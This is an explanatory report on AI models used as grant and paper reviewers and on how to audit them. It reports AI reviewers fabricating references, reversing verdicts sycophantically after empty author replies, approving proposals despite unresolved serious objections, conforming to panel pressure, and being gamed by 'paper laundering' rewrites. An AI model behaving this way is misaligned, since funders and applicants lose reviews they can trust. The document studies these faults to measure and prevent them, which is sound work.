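Kalai and Vempala made a version of this argument earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They call a fact "arbitrary" if the training data can't settle whether it is true, and prove that a well-calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate such facts, even if its training data contain no errors. But most publications are mentioned many times in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why this stage of training should cause a model to hallucinate facts of that kind. Their proof therefore applies better to a reviewer that needs to cite an obscure clinical trial than to one that invents a paper in a famous field.

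*PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about a concept the less often it appears in their training data. It tested models on concepts that do not exist and reports that they behave much as they do with rare ones.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way models are tested keeps later training from removing the fault. Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

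Take an invented test of 100 questions, each asking for a paper that supports some claim. Two models each know 60 of the answers. On the other 40, any guess has a 20% chance of being right. One model guesses every time, and the other admits that it doesn't know:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, errors cost nothing | Score, errors cost one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
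| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, the guessing model finishes eight points ahead and produces 32 false references. With a penalty of one point for each error, it finishes 24 points behind. If the penalty is c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three points.

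Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how they score the tests that dominate model rankings. They argue that adding another hallucination test would do little while the others still reward guessing. Vempala (2026), a co-author, proposes "open rubric" tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, so that a model can guess only when the risk is worthwhile.

The argument shows that these incentives favour guessing, but not how many of the fabricated references in circulation they caused. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the work "entirely theoretical". Preference training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than admitting ignorance. If so, sycophancy and fabrication share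 a cause in raters' preferences, but this too is an argument and not an experiment on references.

### What a review form adds

Reviewing brings several of these conditions together. The reviewer has to say whether the work is new and whether earlier studies support it, which requires knowing the specialised literature. Forms often ask for references, and leaving that space blank makes a review look poor. Many reviewers also have no search tool, so any reference has to come from what the model retained in training.

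Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, describe a system with nearly all of these features. GPT-4o reviewed 290 submissions to a 2024 conference on wireless computing. Its instructions were to answer every question on a fixed list, justify each answer, and avoid replies such as "I don't know". One criterion was whether the paper added something original to existing knowledge. The system's search function covered a database made from the submitted papers, so the model could not use it to look up what other people had already published.

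The researchers sensibly wanted the reviews to be consistent, but their rule forces the model to guess. The instructions forbid it to admit ignorance, which it could do in the invented test above. Li and colleagues list hallucination among the system's problems, but they did not compare reviews with and without the rule, so its effect on fabricated references is unknown.

A funder could test what causes fabricated references without much difficulty. It could run one AI reviewer on the same proposals under four conditions, with or without a literature search and with or without permission to write "I know of no source for this", and count the nonexistent references in each. If permission alone removed most of them, the review form would be the main cause. If they persisted until the model could search, the main cause would be missing knowledge.

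### Separating sycophancy from inability

If a reviewer approves the falls study because it failed to notice the missing comparison group, the approval isn't sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues exclude such "competency failures" from their definition of sycophancy because they occur even when the user has expressed no view. The two faults also need different remedies. Hiding the applicant's name and the board's enthusiasm might correct sycophancy, but it wouldn't help a reviewer that can't recognize a flawed study design.

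A test by Sharma and colleagues shows how to tell sycophancy from ignorance. They chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poet. They then wrote 300 prompts that each asked for an analysis of one of the poems but credited it to another poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it, for example discussing a poem by John Donne as Sylvia Plath's. Ignorance could not explain the error, because the assistants had already named the right poet.

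To test an AI reviewer, the auditor needs a proposal with a known flaw and the same model version that wrote the review. The auditor first asks about the flawed passage neutrally, in a new session, without mentioning a role, applicant or verdict: "What could this study establish about the app's effect on falls?" Asking "What is wrong with this design?" would reveal that there is something to find. The model then reviews the whole proposal under the official instructions, with every sign of anyone's wishes removed. Finally, it reviews the proposal again with the pressure restored, such as the leader's thirty years of experience or the board's support. The auditor runs each step many times, since a single answer may be a fluke.

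These invented results show how often, in 20 runs of each step, a model objected to the missing comparison group:

| Neutral question | Review without pressure | Review with pressure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6 | Sycophancy |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Inability |
| 19 | 5 | 5 | Something else about the reviewing task |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | Weak knowledge and sycophancy together |

The auditor needs the review without pressure to tell the first and third cases apart. In both, the model finds the flaw when asked neutrally but usually misses it when reviewing under pressure. Removing the pressure helps only in the first case. In the third, the model may have overlooked the flaw in the forty-page proposal, or the review form may have directed its attention elsewhere. To check whether the proposal's length is the cause, the auditor can ask the neutral question again with the whole proposal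 attached.

The auditor should also record each verdict, since a model may object to the design in all 20 runs and still approve it. The test should include a sound version of the proposal, with a comparison group. If a model also complains about the comparison group in that version, it complains regardless of the design and may not have understood the flaw.

Balani and Panda's experiment with statistical results uses part of this design. The model misread the results in only 1 of 120 answers under the neutral instruction, so inability doesn't explain why it misread them so often when told to be brutally critical. In those misreadings, it typically doubted a genuine effect, citing the sample size or the suspicious regularity of the results. But the slanted instructions also changed the task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of their effect was sycophancy.

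In Wang and colleagues' experiment with authors' replies, the first review already contained the criticisms, so it partly served the same purpose as the neutral question. Inability therefore can't explain the higher scores there either.

The mixed case in the last row may be common. Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis implies that preference training shifts a model's answers most on questions where it was already unsure. A reviewer with a weak grasp of study design would then miss some flaws and also be the easiest to talk out of the ones it found.

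## What happens when several AI reviewers deliberate?

The main reason to use a panel of AI reviewers is that one may notice a flaw another overlooks, such as the missing comparison group in the falls study. There is some evidence that panels work. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that groups of AI paper reviewers consistently did better than single ones. But a panel can also outvote the only reviewer that found the flaw, or persuade it to drop its objection.

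### When a vote helps

The mathematical case for panels rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that voters' errors are independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another voter's mistake more or less likely. If both assumptions hold, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added.

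For AI reviewers, the first assumption has to hold for flawed proposals in particular. Suppose three independent reviewers each approve 96% of sound proposals and 75% of flawed ones, much like most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested. All three approve a flawed proposal 0.75³ = 42% of the time, and exactly two approve it 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42% of the time, so a majority approves it 84% of the time. The panel therefore approves more flawed proposals than any of its members would alone, and a panel of nine would approve 95%. If each reviewer instead rejected 75% of flawed proposals, a majority of three would reject 84%.

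With lenient reviewers, changing the voting rule does more good than adding votes. Here a single rejection is enough to block approval in the last row:

| Rule | Flawed proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25% | 96% | 121% |
| Majority of three | 16% | 99.5% | 115% |
| One rejection blocks approval | 58% | 88% | 146% |

The stricter rule stops 58% of flawed proposals, but it also blocks 12% of sound ones, where a single reviewer would block 4%.

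The gain is smaller when reviewers make the same errors. Suppose the three reviewers return identical verdicts on half of the proposals and judge the other half independently. The stricter rule then stops only 41% of flawed proposals. If their verdicts were always identical, it would stop 25%, the same as one reviewer.

### The minority veto

Jain and colleagues tested a milder version of this rule on their 14 judges of programming feedback. Under their minority veto, the panel rejected a piece of feedback if at least four judges called it invalid. The panel approved 95.5% of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with only 19.2% rejected under a simple majority.

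Even 19.2% is higher than independent judges would have achieved. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of the invalid feedback, at least half of them would object to the same invalid item only about 4% of the time. These judges must have tended to catch and miss the same errors, which helps a majority find obvious mistakes but leaves fewer additional errors for a veto to catch.

The veto also handled missing answers better. Nearly 10% of the judges' answers were missing or unusable. A majority vote required eight judges to say "valid", so a missing answer counted against the feedback, while the veto counted only objections.

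The rule still passed 69% of the invalid feedback, and Jain and colleagues used human labels to choose the threshold of four. A funder would also need proposals of known quality to find its own threshold, because with stricter reviewers, four objections out of 14 might block most good proposals.

### How many opinions does a panel contain?

Researchers measure shared errors by the correlation between reviewers' mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. For n reviewers with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent votes, and adding more reviewers with the same correlation never raises the total above two.

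*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the 29 unanimous errors may be debatable, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

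The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two further sets of items the best judge beat the panel. The comparison slightly favors the best judge, because Kohli identified it from the results, and a funder without an answer key wouldn't know which model to pick. A panel of correlated judges can also beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations checking product descriptions were worth about 2.6 votes but together did better than any one of them.

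More capable models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges counted as about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

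Part of that overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabeled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among weaker open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so a few bad labels would matter less for them than for judges with an 8% error rate.

The effective number also describes only how much a panel's average verdict varies by chance. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

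### Reviews that resemble one another

These experiments used short items with known answers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, looked at whole reviews of conference papers. They took all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, with Pangram's labels for the AI-generated ones, and also had AI reviewers write new reviews of 60 randomly chosen papers. Software converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum:

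| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper (60 papers) | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers (60 papers) | 0.470 | GPT-5.1 0.646, Claude 0.553 |
| Different papers (whole conference) | 0.467, including AI-assisted reviews | 0.486 |

In every comparison, the AI reviews resembled one another more than the conference's own reviews did. Some of this resemblance comes from stock phrasing. Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The difference grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, so it isn't limited to polite summaries.

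But the difference was much smaller at the real conference than in the simulation. Baumann and colleagues list as a limitation that the simulated reviewers all worked from a single prompt. People who paste papers into chatbots use many prompts and models. A funder that runs every review through one system with one set of instructions would probably get results closer to the simulation's. Similar text doesn't prove similar judgment, since two reviews could discuss the same experiment in the same words and disagree about whether it matters.

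The scores are more direct evidence of shared judgment. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

Baumann and colleagues add that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. As in Bonifazi and colleagues' study, the comparison favours people because their scores had a larger part in the decision. The human average for a paper would also usually have been based on more reviews.

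The same researchers tested what they call paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The model added no experiments, and rewriting each paper cost about $0.25. The researchers tried all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the 60 papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers chose the papers at random, not for their low scores, so luck in the selection can't explain the rise, though it might explain the one in Li and colleagues' experiment with revisions.

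Most of the edits were stylistic and added both emphatic words and hedges. The hedges are unlikely to explain the gain, since they lowered scores in the experiment on confident and cautious wording. Some edits added interpretations that the results did not support. A few may have made the papers clearer, which a reviewer could fairly reward.

The rewrites raised scores from all three reviewing models, so a rewrite that raises one AI reviewer's score may raise the scores of the whole panel. With human reviewers, an author who caters to one reviewer's tastes gains nothing with the next.

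### Why unanimity is weak evidence

Suppose 40% of the proposals a funder receives are flawed, and its reviewers approve 96% of sound proposals and 75% of flawed ones, as in the first example. One approval lowers the chance that a proposal is flawed from 40% to 34%. Three independent approvals lower it to 24%. If the reviewers return identical verdicts on half of the proposals, three approvals lower it only to 30%, and if their verdicts are always identical, the second and third approvals add nothing.

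*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) proposes comparing judges' agreement with one another to their agreement with reality. Its judges were models that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its customers. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real outcomes. Baumann and colleagues' correlations of 0.49 and 0.15 have about the same ratio, but human scores are a much poorer standard than test outcomes.

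Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because reviewers have different expertise, while AI errors add up because the models learned from similar data. They concede that human review is erratic, citing an experiment at NeurIPS in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Their argument can still hold, because disagreement among human reviewers at least shows the chair that a case is uncertain, and a panel of similar models may not disagree in such cases.

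### When the reviewers talk

Discussion could correct some of the reviewers' errors, because a reviewer that has found a flaw can explain it to the others. It could also make the reviews worse if that reviewer gives in to the others. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of how often discussion fails.

Among cases where the members initially disagree and at least one is right, the disagreement collapse rate is the share that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. Suppose two reviewers assess 100 flawed proposals and initially disagree about 20. After discussion, both reject eight of these, both approve seven, and they still disagree about five. The collapse rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, although the discussion produced a wrong consensus in only seven cases.

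The negative agreement rate is meant to measure how often a given panel member abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, but the printed formula counts the rounds after which no member holds the correct answer. These are nearly the same with two members. In a larger panel, the formula would miss a member who gave up the correct answer while another kept it.

Yao and colleagues tested panels of two or three models on multiple-choice questions from two quizzes, MMLU Pro, which covers academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA. The models were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. In one design, the members saw one another's answers and reconsidered their own as equals. In the other, a judge, always Qwen in this comparison, picked the final answer from theirs. These are some of the results, in per cent:

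| Panel and quiz | Best single model | Accuracy, no judge | Accuracy, judge | Collapse, no judge | Collapse, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen, MMLU Pro | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 62.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU Pro | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 | 55.3 | 41.6 |
| Two Qwen and Llama, MMLU Pro | 66.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Two Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen and Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 80.4 | 35.5 |
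| Two Qwen and Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 43.3 | 59.1 |

Pairs without a judge matched the best single model or did worse. Adding a third member or a judge usually helped, and helped a good deal on MMLU Pro. Collapse rates are harder to compare between designs because a judge always settles on one answer, so a panel with a judge can't end in the unresolved disagreement that counts as collapse in a panel without one. In the last row, the judge raised both accuracy and the collapse rate.

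It is also unclear how much the deliberation contributed. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a majority vote on the first answers explains much of the gain credited to debate. A funder should therefore compare a deliberating panel with a vote on its members' first verdicts, as well as with a single reviewer.

Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy for the collapses. They had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score each member from 0 to 100 for echoing the others without independent reasoning. These scores correlated at 0.90 with the negative agreement rate. The high correlation is less surprising than it seems, because the measures overlap. GPT-5-mini's instructions included looking for members who changed an answer to match the others.

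The researchers then gave the members personalities on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Two peacemakers usually did worst, and Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types. Their results support this advice only modestly. Two Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across 45 personality combinations. The best combination beat the panel without assigned personalities by about a quarter of a percentage point, which the best of 45 attempts might do by luck. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best with two troublemakers. Changing the judge's personality made little difference.

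### Dissent that nobody voices

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation for why discussion helps in some studies and hurts in others. In their model, a member that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Voiced dissent moves members towards the right answer at a net rate of γ. A small minority with the right answer can grow only if c is below γ/(γ + a).

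For example, suppose that γ is 0.6 and that members who give way also change their private answer half the time, so a is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.6/1.1, or 55%. If members hide their disagreement more often than that, a correct minority shrinks with each round, and the panel would do better to vote at the start.

To estimate these rates, the researchers compared what each model said in the discussion with its answer to a separate question that it was told nobody else would see. Telling the models to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The gain from discussion shrank as hidden dissent rose above the threshold. When the researchers forced every member to state the majority's answer, the gain nearly vanished.

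Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, hid less disagreement but more often privately adopted the majority's answer. Telling a panel of these models to speak up may therefore do little. Switching the reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. Panel members in the main experiment could share only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so reviewers that can argue at length might behave differently.

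### Does the panel act on correct criticism?

An AI reviewer can raise a sound objection that persuades nobody, and the record of the review can still look thorough. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, mainly using one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In one setup, a pipeline, one copy of the model planned, another solved the problem and a third reviewed the solution. In another, a shared discussion, three copies worked on a common answer, and all three had to approve it before they submitted it.

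| | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more accurate reviewer but usually didn't act on its criticism. The shared discussion acted on nearly all useful criticism, but also accepted false alarms more often. It solved more problems and used about 50% more computation. In a smaller test with a different model, Gemma 3, the gap in the use of criticism was even wider, at 9% for the pipeline and 74% for the shared discussion, although the overall ranking of the designs changed.

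Yang and colleagues also tried requiring the solver in the pipeline to acknowledge each criticism explicitly. The share of useful criticism that changed the next answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the pipeline solved fewer problems. The solver could satisfy the instruction by writing a sentence of acknowledgement without changing its answer.

The percentages won't carry over to proposals, because mathematics problems have answers that a program can check and the two designs differed in several ways at once. But panels reviewing proposals probably also risk acknowledging an objection without acting on it. In the falls study, a chair might write "The panel has carefully considered the concern about the comparison group" and recommend funding the plan unchanged. An auditor with the full record can trace each serious objection from the first review to the final decision and see whether the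 panel answered it, attached a condition, or merely mentioned it. Acting on every objection would also be a mistake, because some objections are wrong.

### Blind first verdicts and different models

With blind first verdicts, each reviewer commits to a score and reasons before it sees anyone else's. Hu and Qu (2026) show why this order matters in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. Six fairly small open-weight models judged whether texts were unsafe. When the models answered alone, a majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless texts. After every model saw a message in which six invented colleagues called the text unsafe, a majority flagged all the harmless texts. When the invented colleagues abstained, a majority still flagged 43%, so asking the models again with colleagues present was enough to shift many verdicts.

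These models followed pushes towards "unsafe" about 75% of the time and pushes towards "safe" only 17% of the time, so the pressure made the panel too harsh. This result doesn't show which way a grant panel would lean, and the commercial models that Hu and Qu tried varied widely.

Several designs for AI panels begin with separate verdicts. In the simulated conference that Li and colleagues built, three reviewers assessed each paper separately before the authors replied. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) describes reviewers that write their own reviews first, then read one another's and may revise. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) adds a moderator that can call on silent members and point out disagreements, but can't hint at the answer because it is shown only the discussion, not the problem.

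When reviewers give their first verdicts blind, they can't copy one another at the start, and the auditor can compare those verdicts with the final scores. If one reviewer of the falls study first rejects it for lack of a comparison group, then approves it after reading two favourable reviews that never mention the problem, the record shows that the reviewer changed its verdict without evidence. Without the first verdict, the panel would appear to have been unanimous all along. Blind verdicts can't prevent such a reversal, though, and they don't help against anything that all the reviewers read in the proposal itself, such as a line about the board's warm support or a rewrite designed to please AI reviewers.

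Using different models to reduce the remaining errors has had mixed results. *SynthAVE* gives an error correlation of 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did (0.42 against 0.40). Combining six leading models with five weaker open-weight ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, because weaker judges add their own mistakes as well as insights. The combined panel did best on a second, harder set of questions.

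Changing only the instructions seems to achieve less. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in shared errors between judges prompted in the same style and judges prompted in different styles, although the styles differed only in how the judges compared answers. Giving copies of one model different personas, as in an experimental panel for grant applications, is a bigger change and could direct their attention to different parts of a proposal, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

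Neither remedy helps with a flaw that every available model misses, because each reviewer will then sincerely approve the proposal on its own. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a way to handle this for factual claims. It uses corrupted claims to measure how often the judges on a panel miss the same errors. Where shared misses are likely, it also checks the claims the judges accept against outside sources.

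## What can the record alone reveal about rubber-stamping?

A funder that has used AI reviewers for a year or two has hundreds of deliberation records, which an auditor can study without rerunning a model. Approvals are the easiest thing to count, but a reviewer that approves nearly everything may be a rubber stamp or may have received good proposals.

### What an approval rate can't show

If s is the share of proposals that are sound, then

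approval rate = s × sound-approval rate + (1 − s) × (100% − flaw-rejection rate).

If a lenient reviewer approves 96% of sound proposals and rejects 25% of flawed ones, it approves the other 75% of flawed proposals. When only 20% of proposals are sound, it approves 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 75%, or 79% of them all. When 80% are sound, it approves 92%, which is only 13 points more. For a careful reviewer that approves 95% of sound proposals and rejects 90% of flawed ones, the same change would raise the approval rate from 27% to 78%.

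An auditor who sees an 85% approval rate therefore can't tell which reviewer produced it. The lenient reviewer would approve 85% of proposals if about 48% were sound, and the careful reviewer would do so if about 88% were.

An auditor can learn more from whether the approval rate changes than from its level, provided the auditor knows how the proposals changed. Suppose a foundation stops preselecting applicants and the proposals become much worse. If its AI reviewer still approves almost the same share, that is good evidence of rubber-stamping. But someone other than the reviewer has to establish that the proposals became worse.

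### Agreement with past decisions

Developers often report an AI reviewer's rate of agreement with past decisions, but this rate can be just as uninformative. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter built on GPT-4o mini on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on proposals. The AI read each proposal with its forum discussion, voting history and market data, then picked an option. Its choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

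But most DAO proposals pass. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, cite acceptance rates of about 75% to 90% on three early platforms. A program that always votes yes would match the same share of outcomes without reading anything. Capponi and colleagues don't report how many of their proposals passed or how such a program would have done.

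Among proposals with a simple for-or-against vote, the AI matched 99.1% of the 2,553 outcomes labelled as involving a change, but only 63.7% of the other 398. It is unclear whether the label describes the proposal or the decision. If it describes the decision, always voting for change would have matched 87% of these outcomes, and the AI's 94% would be a modest improvement.

The AI's lead also depends on an uncertain human baseline. The 76.6% figure, which gives the AI a 16-point lead, is an average over people who had voted at least five times and who chose which votes to take part in. In the breakdown by type of proposal, human agreement averages about 88% when each type is weighted by its size, which reduces the lead to 4 points. In another comparison, based on voting power, the AI scored 91.2% and people 90.8%, a lead of less than half a point.

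On the 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, the AI matched only 54.2% of outcomes. These cases are hard, but agreement on them would be the best evidence of its judgement. Without the discussion and the running tallies, it still matched 91.7% of all outcomes, so it hardly needed the debate to predict the result.

A smaller experiment gives the full counts. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, had three OpenAI models judge 102 past proposals from one organisation, PowerDAO, which had accepted 70 and rejected 32. The last row is a program that approves everything:

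| Reviewer | Agreement with the DAO | Accepted proposals approved | Rejected proposals rejected | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 67% | 80% | 38% | 118% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 46% | 75% | 121% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 34% | 91% | 125% |
| Approves everything | 69% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

None of the models agreed with the DAO as often as the program would have, and the model that agreed most caught the fewest rejected proposals. Jansen and Verdot prefer GPT-5 because they weight a wrong approval ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection. With that weighting, GPT-5 gets 76 penalty points and GPT-4-mini 214, but rejecting everything would get only 70. These differences are small for a sample with 32 rejections, and the DAO's decisions may have been wrong.

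### A log of 200 records

An auditor can learn more from how the reviewer reached each verdict. Suppose a foundation has a log of 200 records, each containing three scores that an AI reviewer gave a proposal. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 6 or more means approval. The reviewer gives the first score before it sees anyone else's opinion and the second after the author has had a chance to reply. It then reads the verdicts of two other AI reviewers and writes a final review with the third score.

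The reviewer approves 130 proposals at first, 155 after the replies and 170 in the end. The final approval rate is 85%, which by itself could belong to either the lenient or the careful reviewer above.

### Concern-approval conflicts

To count the reviews that object and approve all the same, someone reads each final review with the score and recommendation hidden. The coder marks any objection that would defeat the project's purpose if it were true, and notes whether the review resolves it, either with a condition or by explaining why it matters little. Only then does the coder look at the verdict. The conflict rate is

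approvals with an unresolved serious objection ÷ all reviews with a serious objection.

In the invented log, 60 reviews contain a serious objection. Of these, 27 reject the proposal, 9 approve it and resolve the objection, and 24 approve it without resolving the objection. The conflict rate is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%. Dividing by all 200 reviews would give 12%, and would make the rate misleadingly low for a reviewer that seldom objects.

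Whether a review's score conflicts with its stated concerns depends on the pass mark. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), three OpenAI models reviewed papers with invented results, and GPT-5 checked the reviews for concerns about integrity. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers, depending on the tricks used to make them persuasive, and often did so despite raising such concerns. *BadScientist* derived two pass marks from 200 real conference papers. One reproduced the conference's acceptance rate, and the other was the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance. A review that raised integrity concerns but gave a score between the two marks would contradict itself under the lower mark and be a consistent rejection under the higher one.

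Some conflicts have innocent causes. If a form requires at least one major weakness, the reviewer will list one even for an excellent proposal. Models also use strong words for small problems, so two coders should assign labels separately and then compare them.

A low rate of conflict between a reviewer's stated reasons and its approvals doesn't rule out rubber-stamping, because a reviewer that overlooks every flaw has no criticisms for its approvals to contradict. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes simulated company boards made up of language models. Boards that trusted AI rated flawed proposals to delegate decisions to AI as more feasible and less risky than sceptical boards did. The trusting boards' approvals fitted their stated reasons, so an auditor looking for conflicts would have found few.

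### Evidence-free reversals

Finding these requires reading the replies. A coder who can't see the scores marks whether each reply contains new data, a new argument, a change to the plan, or a pointer to a passage that the reviewer had missed. A reply with none of these is empty, however confident or learned it sounds. The auditor then compares the scores just before and just after each reply:

evidence-free reversal rate = changes after empty replies ÷ all empty replies.

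Coders have to label each turn separately. Suppose the leader of the falls study first insists that her design is sound, and the reviewer raises the study's score from 3 to 6. In a later letter she offers to add a comparison group, and the reviewer raises the score to 8. If a coder labels the whole exchange as containing new evidence, the first increase won't be counted as one made without new evidence.

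In the log, authors replied in 120 cases, and the reviewer gave a second score in all 200:

| | Reply with new evidence or argument | Empty reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Score rose | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Score fell | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Score unchanged | 16 | 34 | 70 |
| Rejections turned into approvals | 9 of 20 | 16 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

The reviewer changed its score after 36 of 70 empty replies, or 51%. It also reversed 40% of its rejections after empty replies and 45% after replies with some substance. The similarity of these two rates is more worrying than either rate alone because it suggests that the content of a reply made little difference, though the samples are small.

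Wang and colleagues' experiment with insistent authors had no control in which the reviewer was simply asked to score again. The last column provides a rough one. When authors didn't reply, the reviewer raised 5 of 80 scores and lowered 5, so being asked again doesn't explain the 35 rises. The comparison is rough because authors who don't reply aren't a random sample, and here the reviewer had already approved 70 of the 80.

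A reversal after an empty reply can still be correct. The reviewer may have noticed its own mistake on a second reading, or the coder may have missed a technical argument that the reviewer understood. An auditor should have a specialist read a sample of the reversals before calling them sycophantic.

### The direction of score changes

A simpler measure doesn't require coding the replies. The auditor subtracts each first score from the second and averages the differences. If the reviewer scored honestly the first time, the average should be close to zero, even though many individual scores will change.

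An honest score already accounts for what the reviewer expects to learn. Suppose the reviewer of the falls study thinks there is a 40% chance that the team has a good answer about the comparison group. The plan would deserve an 8 with a good answer and a 3 without one, so the honest first score is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. Later, the score should rise by 3 points in 40% of such cases and fall by 2 points in the other 60%, which makes the average change zero. A reviewer who expected its score to rise on average should have given a higher score at the start.

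A weak answer therefore has to count against a proposal. If the reviewer raises its score from 5 to 8 after good answers but leaves it at 5 after poor ones, its scores will rise by 1.2 points on average.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) uses the same principle, which statisticians call the martingale property. The paper writes it as E[Δb | b = p] = 0, meaning that the expected change in a belief is zero, whatever its current value p.

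There are honest reasons why scores might rise all the same:

- Some reviewers give a provisional low score until the author answers. If the falls study gets a 3 at first and an 8 after a good answer, the average rise is 2 points.
- Authors may reply only when they have a strong case. An auditor who looks only at proposals with replies will then see mostly rises, and has to include the silent authors.
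- The author may improve the plan, so that the second score is for a better proposal.
- A reviewer that often misreads proposals will raise its scores when authors correct it. Its first reviews were poor, but the changes are justified.

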